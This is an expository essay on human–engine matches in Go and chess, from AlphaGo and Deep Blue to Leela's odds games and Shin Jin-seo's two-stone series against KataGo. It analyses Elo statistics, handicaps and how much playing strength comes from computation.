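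Lee's win might have exposed a weakness in AlphaGo, or he might just have played one very good game. Hassabis said the loss would help his team find and fix AlphaGo's weaknesses. Lee said one weakness was that AlphaGo had difficulty responding to certain unexpected moves. Redmond saw what looked like a similar mistake in the middle of the board at move 48 of game 5. The Korean professional Song Taegon thought Lee had begun to read how AlphaGo played.

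However, AlphaGo won game 5 despite move 48, and Hassabis acknowledged in his log that the move may have been a good new idea. Lee's wedge probably did not win by force, because if move 79 was a mistake, AlphaGo had a better reply. This version of AlphaGo very likely misjudged some kinds of position, but Lee found only one, under great pressure, and never showed that he could reach another at will. People have since beaten other Go engines with repeatable methods, which is much stronger evidence of a weakness.

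### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero left out

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. It began with random moves and learned only from self-play. It used one network instead of two, without the quick playouts or hand-made descriptions of the board that AlphaGo had used. The only human knowledge it kept was the rules, the shape of the board and the fact that a position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections.

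After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version that beat Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. It ran on four of Google's TPU chips, while the older version used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

| Version | Best-known result | Human games in training | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
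|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60–0 online, beat Ke Jie 3–0 | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | No | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

These ratings come from games between programs at five seconds a move. They are good evidence that each version could beat the one before it, but only indirect evidence of how the programs compare with human players.

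AlphaZero dropped most of what was specific to Go. It no longer exploited the symmetry of the Go board, and it allowed for draws. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues used one algorithm with nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 and beat Elmo, a champion shogi engine, 90–8 with two draws. It also beat the chess engine Stockfish, though people dispute whether that match was fair.

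The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, with 5,000 TPUs generating the self-play games. The network that had learned Go could not play chess.

### Is learned play closer to human thought?

Deep Blue's critics could attribute its win to the enormous number of positions it examined. Silver and colleagues pointed out that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had, because its policy network selected them better and its value network evaluated them more precisely. They called this approach "perhaps closer to how humans play". The AlphaZero paper makes the same argument about chess, where AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million.

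The networks resemble what players call intuition. A strong player immediately sees a few candidate moves and often knows who is ahead without calculating. AlphaGo Zero's network, choosing moves without search, was rated 3055, close to the rating of the full engine that beat Fan Hui. In the 2016 version, much of this ability came from imitating people. The blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) credits imitation with AlphaGo's main advantage over earlier programs. The search worked better with the policy network that imitated humans than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves.

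A program can search fewer positions than Deep Blue and still search a great many. In one minute AlphaZero would examine about 4.8 million chess positions, while the master in de Groot's experiment considered 44 in all. Stockfish searched roughly 900 times as many positions as AlphaZero, and AlphaZero roughly 100,000 times as many as the master, so by this measure AlphaZero was much closer to Stockfish than to a person. Banks (2016), in *Go wins for Google AI program*, wrote after the second game in Seoul that "the brute force of computation" had won. That claim is not absurd, although it ignores how selective the search was.

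The engines also learned very differently from people. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, which would take a person more than 1,300 years at ten games a day. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and tactics, but was slow to learn ladders, which are chases across the board that beginners learn in their first lessons. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero played much better, and they concluded that AlphaGo Zero's strategy might be "qualitatively different" from human play.

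In one sense, Deep Blue was the more humanlike engine. Grandmasters chose its openings and helped shape its evaluation function, so a person could look up why it valued a rook as it did. AlphaGo Zero had no such help, and a person can't look up the reasons for its network's evaluations. The claim that AlphaGo resembles a human player therefore holds for one feature, the use of learned judgement to limit search, and fits the 2016 version better than its stronger successors, but such resemblance has no bearing on whether an engine is the better player.

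### What Lee has said since

Lee retired in 2019. In August 2026 he told the Korean newspaper 파이낸셜뉴스 (연, 2026, *"나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수*) that he would certainly play the match again and that it was an honour to have been first. He regretted knowing so little about AI and preparing so poorly, and thought that more preparation might have changed a good deal. It might have won him another game, but given AlphaGo Master's 60 wins only ten months later, it would hardly have kept people ahead for long.

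In the same interview, Lee called himself the first person to lose his job to AI. He had learned Go as an art, which should have no correct answers, but players now study with engines that are in effect an answer sheet. He had hoped to show others new ways to play, but saw little point in continuing once his task was to understand and follow the engines.

Lee does not think that this has made players worse. In *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, 장 (2026) reports him saying that he and Shin Jin-seo, today's strongest player, are as far apart as heaven and earth, and that Go proves people improve quickly by learning from AI. If he is right, people can now play Go better than the Seoul match suggests, although Shin still needed two extra stones to beat KataGo. 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026) reports that Lee said in a lecture that July that engines had widened the gap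 between professionals, because the best players make better use of them.

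## How much does a match score tell us about the gap in strength?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1, and a later version won 60 quick games in a row against other professionals. Chess and Go players usually measure the gap in strength in Elo points, using a system that the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. Converting a match score into Elo points takes one line of arithmetic, but after only five games the result can easily be wrong by hundreds of points. The result also means something different if one side started with an advantage.

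### From a score to a rating gap

If one player's rating is *D* points above the other's, the Elo formula predicts that this player will score, on average,

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

per game, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For equal players *D* is 0 and *E* is 1/2. With a lead of 200 points, *E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 1 / 1.316 = 0.76.

| Rating lead | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
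|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 50% | 64% | 76% | 91% | 99% |

The prediction is an average score, not a chance of winning. A chess player could score 76 points in 100 games by winning 76 and losing 24, or by winning 52 and drawing 48.

Turned round, the formula gives the lead that would make a given score the expected one:

*D* = 400 × log₁₀(*E* / (1 − *E*)).

AlphaGo scored 80% against Lee, so its estimated rating lead, *D*, is 400 × log₁₀(4), or about 241 points. Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov gives a lead of about 58 points. But quite different leads would also produce these scores fairly often.

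Suppose two players are equally strong and never draw. Five games can then go in 32 equally likely ways. A given player wins all five games in one of these and four games in another five, so the chance of scoring 4–1 or better is 6 in 32, or about 19%. Over three games, the same player wins at least two in 4 cases out of 8, which is half because one of the two equal players must win the match.

The same kind of calculation gives the range of leads that fit a score, shown in the last column below. The range excludes any lead at which a score at least this high, or at least this low, would occur less than once in 40 matches.

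| AlphaGo's opponent | Score | Lead that predicts the score | Leads that fit the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4–1 | 241 | −161 to 918 |
| Ke Jie, 2017 | 3–0 | No finite number | −154 or more |
| Professionals online, 2016–17 | 60–0 | No finite number | 479 or more |

The five games in Seoul, taken alone, are consistent with an AlphaGo somewhat weaker than Lee and also with one that would beat him 199 times in 200. The 60 online games rule out the first possibility, at least for quick games, but they set no upper limit on AlphaGo's lead, because the formula predicts a perfect score only for an infinite lead.

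Measuring a modest gap in strength reliably takes far more games than any public match has had. Without draws, the standard error of an average score (the typical size of its chance error) is 0.5/√*n* after *n* games. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to score 64%, which is two standard errors above 50% after about 50 games. A 20-point lead takes about 1,200 games to reach the same threshold. Draws reduce the standard error, by about 30% if half the games between two equal players are drawn.

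All this assumes that the players' strength stays the same throughout a match. In 1997 it probably did not, since IBM could change Deep Blue between games and Kasparov never fully recovered from the second one.

### Why human and engine ratings are on different scales

The Elo formula predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change its predictions. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it. FIDE's ratings come from games between people, while engine lists come from games between engines at fixed speeds on fixed hardware. Unless the two pools play each other often, there is no way to tell how many points to add to one list to match the other. A point may also represent a different gap in strength on each list, because a change that gains an engine 100 points against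 other engines might not gain it 100 against people.

Even two rating lists of human players can differ by hundreds of points. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine that follows AlphaZero's methods. Several versions play on Lichess, a free chess website, and start each game without one or more of their pieces. The version without a queen, playing White with one minute a side for the whole game, scored 338 wins, 50 draws and 58 losses against people rated above 3000 on Lichess at that speed.

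Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who works on these versions, gave those figures in a forum exchange with Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. A score of 81% corresponds to a rating 256 points above the opposition, which averaged about 3100, so Kaufman put the engine at roughly 3350. He explained that Lichess ratings for one-minute games run far above its ratings for slightly longer ones, which in turn run far above FIDE's. Kasparov's FIDE rating of 2820 in 1997 therefore can't be compared directly with the engine's 3350, and the gap doesn't show that Leela without a queen would have beaten him easily. On the Lichess one-minute list, 3350 was about the rating of the best human.

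People often ignore this when they quote engine ratings. A forum member replying to Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, called Leela a "4000 ELO monster". If that rating were on FIDE's scale, a person rated 2850 should score about one point in every 750 games against Leela. Nobody has played those games, and playing them would be a poor way to test the rating.

### Why the stronger side gives odds

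Once one side wins nearly every game played without a handicap, more such games reveal little about the gap in strength. An engine 600 Elo points ahead would most likely win a ten-game match 10–0, and so would one 1,200 points ahead. If no games are drawn, an estimate of the gap from a hundred games has a standard error of about 35 points when the true score is 50% and about 175 points when it is 99%.

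A handicap brings the score back towards 50%, where each game is most informative. It also gives the weaker player a reason to play. Go players have long used extra stones as a handicap.

A match at odds measures only *G* − *H*, where *G* is the engine's lead in ordinary games and *H* is the number of Elo points it loses to the handicap. Recovering *G* requires a separate estimate of *H*, which is difficult because the chess matches of the past few years suggest that *H* varies.

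### Chess without a knight or a rook

In a game at knight odds, the stronger side starts without one of its knights. This is a deficit of three pawns in Shannon's sample formula, and it would nearly always decide a game between two masters of equal strength. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six rapid games at knight odds against Komodo, one of the strongest engines of the day, and won 5–1. The result suggests that a knight was too large a handicap for an engine playing a grandmaster.

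Leela's results since then look very different. The last column below gives the human side's gap in strength at the odds played, so zero would mean an even match with the piece missing.

| Human side | Leela's missing piece | Time for the human | Score, human–Leela | Elo gap at those odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | 0.5–8.5 | −492 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 s a move | 2–14 | −338 |
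| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s a move | 4.5–9.5 | −130 |
| Joel Benjamin | Knight | Slow (classical) | 4.5–3.5 | +44 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | 9–22 | −155 |

Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, is one of the best players in the world at fast chess. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* reports that he won the first game at knight odds, drew two later ones and lost the other 13, ten of them in a row. His score of 2 out of 16 implies a gap of 338 rating points. He had planned to play only three games but kept going in the hope of a second win, which he never got. Had he stopped after three, he would have lost 1–2, which implies a gap of only 120 points. Even 16 games leave a wide margin of error. Within two standard errors, his true score could be as high as about 26%, so the gap could be as small as 180 points.

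He was talking to an audience while he played and had prepared no openings, so he might have done somewhat better in a serious match. He still did much better than his rivals. Other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version of Leela, which puts them about 550 rating points below it. None of them won a game, so that 4% came entirely from draws. Caruana, then the world number two, drew one of his nine games in January 2025.

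At rook odds Nakamura won two games, drew five and lost seven. He had expected the larger handicap to make more difference. Taken at face value, the scores imply that the rook was worth 208 points more to him than the knight, but they differ by only about 1.7 standard errors. Leela also had a faster graphics card in the second match, although Kaufman thought this helped only modestly. Nakamura had White in eight of the 14 games.

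Benjamin, the grandmaster who helped IBM prepare Deep Blue, is rated much lower than Nakamura or Caruana, but he beat Leela at knight odds in January 2025. He had hours to think, while Leela moved in about a second. He won the first two games and drew the third. Leela's operators then let it search 30,000 positions a move instead of 20,000, and it won one of the remaining five games and drew the other four. Kaufman said the improvement might be coincidence, which is plausible with so few games.

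The largest test in slow play took place on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games at rook odds against players with FIDE ratings from 1900 to 2463. Leela played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once on one home computer, and won 18, drew eight and lost five. It scored 71% against players with an average rating of 2166, so its performance rating, the rating that predicts that score against those opponents, was 2321.

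That is about the level of a FIDE master, two titles below grandmaster. It may be an underestimate, because 12 of the 17 players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. Prize money gave the players a reason to try. In all five human wins, the winner's accuracy score, measured with the engine Stockfish, was at least 97%, and some people lost with scores above 90%.

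### Why a missing piece has no fixed price

The value of the same handicap varies across these matches, and the time control affects it most. At rook odds in three-minute games, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. In Jerusalem, where players had 90 minutes, it was 2321. Leela plays quickly in both cases, so most of the nearly 600-point difference comes from people playing better with more time. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the usual difference between blitz and slow play is about 500 points and suspects that it is larger in odds games. A player defending an extra rook has to work through one complication after another, which is easier with more time.

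The choice of knight also matters. Leela scored evenly against Benjamin without its king's knight but struggled without its queen's knight. Nakamura only played against Leela without its king's knight. The type of opponent also affects the result. In Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was 2417 against titled players but 2321 overall, although a rating should not depend on the opponents. The report's explanation is that Leela often accepts an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly for it. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

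Leela keeps the position complicated in odds games because of how its operators prepare it. An ordinary engine's search assumes that the opponent will reply about as well as the engine would. When the engine starts a knight down, it rates every line as bad, and its search doesn't particularly favour confusing positions over simple ones. It may therefore exchange pieces and reach a lost ending. Leela's odds versions use a network trained for positions with a piece missing, and they play as if the opponent is just good enough to score 50% with the extra piece. An opponent of that strength makes mistakes, so Leela does better by keeping the position complicated and waiting for them.

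The forum member who called Leela a monster thought that it chose the "trickiest" move over the strongest one, and that this worked well against people but would probably fail against engines. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that a side that is behind should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because having eight units of material against nine is better than having four against five. He reported that in his team's tests against programs trained on human games, the odds versions did far better than any normal engine at giving odds. He expected a smaller but still clear advantage against traditional engines.

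This is probably a large part of why Smerdon beat Komodo so easily and Nakamura lost so heavily to Leela, though Smerdon also had more time for each game and Leela had newer hardware. Because of the specialised training, adding Nakamura's 338 points to the value of a knight in games between equal masters, or in Smerdon's match, does not give Leela's lead in ordinary chess. A better result at odds also does not necessarily mean a stronger engine. The network Leela used in Jerusalem was a year old, and Leela's recent progress at rook odds had come from changes to the search made for odds play.

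The familiar piece values are no guide either. The Leela Chess Zero report argues that they apply to endings, when a rook has open lines to move along, whereas in the starting position the rook sits in a corner behind its own pawns. Counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1, the report values a missing knight at about 3, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. It estimates that in slow chess the engine would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2600 when giving knight odds and about 2400 when giving rook odds. That 200-point difference is close to the 208 points from Nakamura's two matches, though given the margins of error the agreement may be luck.

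Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, also questioned using champions to calibrate a handicap. He saw no reason to assume that the best player in normal chess would also be the best at one-minute games with an extra queen, where quick handling of the mouse matters. He thought someone rated 2600 might do better than Magnus Carlsen. If so, these matches partly measure skill at playing with odds, which players rarely practise.

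### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played KataGo in a best-of-three match in Seoul. Shin played Black and had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), an online course on the match, explains that people could no longer compete with the best engines on even terms, so the organisers chose the handicap and time limits to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

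Shin had five hours for each game, followed by a single 30-second period. KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), which cites the Korean news agency Yonhap. It was not allowed to calculate during Shin's turns. The longest game lasted 290 moves, so KataGo had at most 48 minutes for its 145 turns.

Two stones are a large advantage at this level. 羊城晚报 put the initial lead at about 17 points of territory, and Yonhap put it at 18.5. A learner on Go Magic's course reported an engine estimate of 19 points, and would have preferred that Shin receive the points instead of the stones. Stones differ slightly from points because they also help in nearby fights.

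Engine analysis gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of every game, but he lost the first one. KataGo surprised him early on, his estimated chances began to fall after move 70, and KataGo was ahead by move 102. Shin resigned after 245 moves. The loss shows that the 99% estimate is a poor guide to a person's chances. It is based on both sides continuing to play about as well as the engine does, and Shin had about 143 turns in the second game alone on which he could play worse than that.

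Shin had spent more than a month preparing a strategy for the match. In the second game, on 19 July, he steered KataGo into a long opening pattern that players call Mi's flying dagger. It lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo still attacked, and Shin's lead had shrunk to about six points when he cut off a large white group in the centre at move 160. The cut raised his lead to eight points but made the position more complicated, so his estimated chance of winning dropped from 99% to 98%. It later fell as low as 89%, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he had thought he was losing. He found the right sequence and won by 4.5 points after 4 hours and 50 minutes.

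Two days later Shin won the third game much more comfortably. KataGo changed its opening, and he answered with solid moves and took territory where he could. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which also relays Yonhap's reporting, links this style to his plan to avoid fights and keep safe territory. His one major attack began at move 80 and gave him a large black area from the upper side to the centre. He then checked the count repeatedly and played safe until the end. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, according to 천's *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (2026).

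Shin's plan was the reverse of Leela's in odds games, because a simple game helps the side that is ahead while a confusing one helps the side that is behind. 羊城晚报 adds a psychological reason for avoiding fights. When an engine starts one or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent feels almost sure that it has already worked out the continuation, and may give way unnecessarily.

The margins give some idea of how the two sides played after the handicap. Shin began about 18.5 points ahead. KataGo recovered the whole deficit in the first game, about 14 points in the second, which Shin won by 4.5, and about seven in the third, which he won by 11.5. By this measure, KataGo outplayed him in all three. The margins don't predict the result of an even game, though, because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to make a win safer, as AlphaGo did against Ke Jie. Without the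 two stones, Shin would have had to take more risks, and he could have lost by much more or, occasionally, won.

### What the headlines claimed

After the first game, the headline of 세계일보's *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026) described AI as a wall that Shin, too, had failed to get over. Two days later, 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) said he was the first human to break through it. One game had changed the coverage, though nobody had reason to think that Shin's strength or KataGo's had changed much in those two days.

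Some reports stated the handicap more prominently than others. 서울신문 mentioned it in its summary, while 강 (2026), in *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*, gave it in the photo caption but not the headline. PC Gamer announced the first human series win and also wrote that Shin "became the first human to defeat the AI platform KataGo on July 21". He had already won a game on 19 July, and other people had beaten KataGo on even terms by exploiting a blind spot that Shin's strategy did not rely on. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though with two handicap stones.

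Shin beat KataGo twice in three games at two stones, so he can win under these conditions. The series is much weaker evidence of how often he would. If his true chance in each game were only 30%, he would still win at least two games out of three in about 22% of such matches, compared with 78% if it were 70%. A 2–1 score fits any chance from 9% to 99% a game, by the same once-in-40 standard as for AlphaGo's matches. In Elo points, that puts him anywhere from about 390 below KataGo to 830 above it, with the two-stone handicap included.

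Earlier results make the win more impressive than the score alone does. According to 观察者网, the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo pointed out that KataGo had been winning overwhelmingly against professionals when giving them a two-stone handicap. Yonhap reported that people in the Go world would have counted even one win as a success. Shin may be considerably better at this handicap than the professionals who tried before him, or his preparation and five hours of thinking time may have made the difference. But the lower we thought his chances were beforehand, the more of the result we should attribute to luck.

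Yonhap took the comeback as proof that people can still compete with the best engines and keep improving. It is plausible that people keep improving, and the match gives that claim some support. Whether they can still compete depends on what "compete" means, because KataGo gave a handicap in every game. As with Leela, the score measures KataGo's lead minus the value of two stones, and those stones might be worth less against a version of KataGo trained specifically to give handicaps.

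Go has an old method for estimating such a gap. In the ten-game matches called *jubango*, a player who fell four games behind received a larger handicap, and the match continued. If Shin and KataGo played this way for several dozen games, with the same time limits and the same four graphics cards, they would settle near the handicap at which each wins half the time. Three games at two stones cannot show whether that handicap is closer to one stone or to three.

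## Does a machine's win count if it used far more computation?

At its average speed in the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in a three-minute search, compared with 44 for the chess master in de Groot's experiment. It therefore examined about 500 million positions for each one the master did. People often object that such a win measures hardware rather than skill.

How well a player chooses moves depends on how much it calculates and how much it gets out of each calculation. If skill means only the second, a less skilled player can still win by calculating more. The objection that the machine used more computation is then a claim that the human would have won if both sides had calculated the same amount, though no such match was played.

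Even if the machine used far more computation, it still won, and on that hardware it may still be the stronger player. We don't correct for speed when people play each other, either. A grandmaster who can work through twice as many lines in an hour is a better player. But an engineer can install a faster chip without changing the program, so it makes sense to ask how much of a win came from each, and one way to find out is to slow the machine down.

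### How much strength extra search buys

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small chess network through self-play and tested it with different amounts of search against copies of Stockfish limited to a fixed number of positions per move. The network's rating rose from 1,658 without search to 2,456 with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. These ratings are on Braun's own scale, with a margin of about 50 points each. The first 100 searches added about 800 points, while increasing the number from 10,000 to 100,000 added only 137.

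Classical engines also gain less from each further doubling of their thinking time. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a collection of computer chess tests, Stockfish 9 played against itself with twice as much time for one side. The side with more time gained 109 points when its opponent had 15 seconds for 40 moves, and 45 points when its opponent had 20 minutes.

Go engines seem to gain more from extra computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that a KataGo network without search would be rated about 2738 on goratings.org, which rates professional players. That is the level of a weak professional. The network would reach about 3063 with eight visits a move and about 4500 with 512, when the top human was at 3845. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) estimates that a Go network of a different design gains 111 points from one doubling of visits, at far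 higher visit counts.

| Engine | Range of search | Elo gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Braun's chess network | 100 to 1,000 searches a move | 141 |
| Braun's chess network | 1,000 to 10,000 searches a move | 57 |
| Braun's chess network | 10,000 to 100,000 searches a move | 41 |
| Stockfish 9 | 15 to 30 seconds for 40 moves | 109 |
| Stockfish 9 | 20 to 40 minutes for 40 moves | 45 |
| KataGo | 8 to 512 visits a move | 240 |
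| Go network of a different design | 32,768 to 65,536 visits a move | 111 |

The 2022 estimate is that KataGo becomes superhuman beyond about 128 visits a move, only about three times as many positions as de Groot's master considered, although he was playing chess rather than Go. Nobody has tested this estimate in a match against people. It relies on a chain of games between engines, including ELF OpenGo, which beat four leading professionals 20–0, and it assumes that rating differences add up along the chain. Even if the estimate is off by several doublings, KataGo does not need millions of positions for each one a human considers to be superhuman.

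Deep Blue probably needed its hardware to beat Kasparov. Its team expected about 200 Elo points from every tenfold increase in speed when planning the machine, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). At that rate, if Deep Blue and Kasparov were about equal in 1997, a version running at a tenth of the speed would have scored about 24% against him. The 2022 paper found a similar relationship in chess programs from 1957 to 2019, with a gain of 242 points for every tenfold increase. Some of that gain must have come from better programming, because the programs on faster machines were usually newer.

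### Modern engines on old computers

Running a new program at the speed of an old machine separates the effect of better software from that of faster hardware. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with the engine Stockfish 8. Hippke simulated slower computers by limiting the number of positions the engine could search. He measured how much strength it lost and looked up which machines could have searched that many positions. His answer was an Intel 486, a home computer processor sold in 1994.

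A year later, Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* revised this to a home computer from 1997. Ordinary chess programs for home computers did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress. The 1997 date is uncertain by several years in either direction. In Hippke's table, Stockfish 8 passes a rating of 2850 at around 90,000 positions a move. By one of his benchmarks, a home computer from 1989 could search twice that many in three minutes, if the program fitted in its memory.

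Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) carries a chess enthusiast's account of a newer test, on a computer that really was slow. The enthusiast, EvilNalu, ran Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero, which has roughly the processor of a cheap phone from 2010. Stockfish still easily beat Fritz Bahrain, the program that drew with Kramnik in 2002. EvilNalu then slowed the processor until Stockfish 17.1 searched only 1,600 positions a second, and gave it one-thirtieth of the time allowed to its next opponent, Stockfish 1.0 on a modern computer. EvilNalu rated that opponent at 2850 because it was slightly stronger than Fritz.

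Stockfish 17.1 finally lost, scoring 36 points out of 100. It usually reached good positions but, when short of time, missed tactics only two to four moves deep. With twice as much time it scored 59.5, equivalent to a rating of about 2900. Over a 60-move game, that doubled time allowed it about 16,000 positions a move, 1.4 million times fewer than Deep Blue examined and about 360 times as many as de Groot's master.

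An old engine is an imperfect substitute for a grandmaster, who would probably have punished different mistakes. Still, the margin is so large that hardware cannot be the main reason engines beat people at chess today. A modern program would still play at about the level of a world champion without nearly all of the advantage that Deep Blue had over a human in positions searched.

Better software and faster hardware have both contributed to recent progress. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, another post from 2021, Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13. Good home computers had become only about eight times as fast over the same period. He credits software with 50–70% of the improvement, though he tested only fast games. The lower figure comes from a rating list that covers many engines. The higher one comes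 from the Stockfish project's own tests, which exaggerate differences because versions of one engine play each other.

The Stockfish project has since measured a further gain. According to its *Useful data* page, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in very fast games, and about 16 times as much in games of a minute or more a side.

### Chess without search

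Some programs choose a move without looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would rate a move. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. On Lichess, it earned a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs.

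Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. The ratings come from largely separate pools of players. People also resign in lost positions, whereas programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing games. When every good move looked certain to win, it kept switching plans. The team fixed this by having Stockfish confirm such positions and choose among the winning moves, so the program got some help from search.

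Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call networks of this kind master strength and avoid the word "grandmaster". They point out that people have tested the networks almost entirely in online blitz, and never in slow games. The one other result they mention is a five-game exhibition against a player rated about 2100. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), one of Leela's networks wins all five games against an opponent of about that strength. That result is consistent with master strength but is little evidence of how the network would do against grandmasters.

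These networks also now need much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a Leela network that evaluates only the current position and plays the move it ranks highest. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2374 using 7.6 billion arithmetic operations a move, while the largest network by Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2299 using 427 billion. IBM gives Deep Blue's processing speed as 11.38 billion operations a second, so the Leela network chooses a move with less arithmetic than Deep Blue's processors could do in one second.

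Arguably, a program that plays without an explicit search has only moved its calculation from the match to the training. To produce training examples for their network, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish rate 15 billion moves, which would take one processor about 8,864 days. Such a program may also still be looking ahead during play, since Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that Leela's networks compute future moves internally. But human masters also train for years, and we don't usually consider their skill less real because of it.

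A strong chess engine needs little equipment. In 2018, an early version of Leela, playing with search on a single GTX 1060, a graphics card for home computers, beat the American grandmaster Andrew Tang 40–4. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* reports that Leela won all six of the slower games, in which each side had at least five minutes. Tang drew three of the eight one-minute games. He won one and drew three of the other 30 games, most of which gave each side 15 seconds.

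Tang's win came after Leela spent less than a tenth of a second on a move and lost its queen to a simple tactic. Its network gave the losing move a probability of 90% and the refutation only 10%. Lichess estimates that the search would have found the mistake within a quarter of a second. Because most of the games were so short, the score is weaker evidence of Leela's strength in slow chess than it seems. A home graphics card is also powerful by 1997 standards. A GTX 1060 can do about 4 trillion operations a second, roughly 350 times IBM's figure for Deep Blue.

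### What would equal computation mean?

Counting positions is a poor way to compare how much computation players use. Leela's network does billions of operations to judge one position, while Deep Blue's chips just added up scores for a list of features. We also don't know how much work a grandmaster's brain does to "consider" a position, or how many positions it rejects before the player is aware of them.

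If computation is measured in operations, Kasparov may have used more of it than Deep Blue. Published estimates for the brain run from about 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, because researchers disagree about which details of a nerve cell's activity matter. Over three minutes, that is between 1.8 × 10^15 and 1.8 × 10^19 operations, compared with about 2 × 10^12 for Deep Blue by IBM's figure. By this count, Kasparov used at least 900 times as much computation as the machine. IBM's figure excludes most of the work done by the special chess chips, but even if that work made the total a thousand times larger, Deep Blue would only just reach the bottom of the human range.

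A defender of Kasparov could fairly answer that most of his brain was busy with other things, such as vision and posture. Nobody knows how to separate out the part that was playing chess. The same amount of computation can also add more or less playing strength depending on how it is organised. In the Stockfish project's tests, eight times as much thinking time gained 218 Elo points, while eight processor threads running at once gained 179.

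Energy is easier to measure. Shin's second game against KataGo lasted 4 hours and 50 minutes. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so his used

20 W × 4.83 h ≈ 97 watt-hours.

KataGo's four graphics cards draw up to 350 watts each and worked for at most 48 minutes, so they used at most

4 × 350 W × 0.8 h = 1,120 watt-hours,

leaving out the rest of the computer and the time it spent waiting. KataGo therefore used up to about 12 times as much energy as Shin's brain. If we count his whole body, at about 100 watts, the ratio falls to a little over two.

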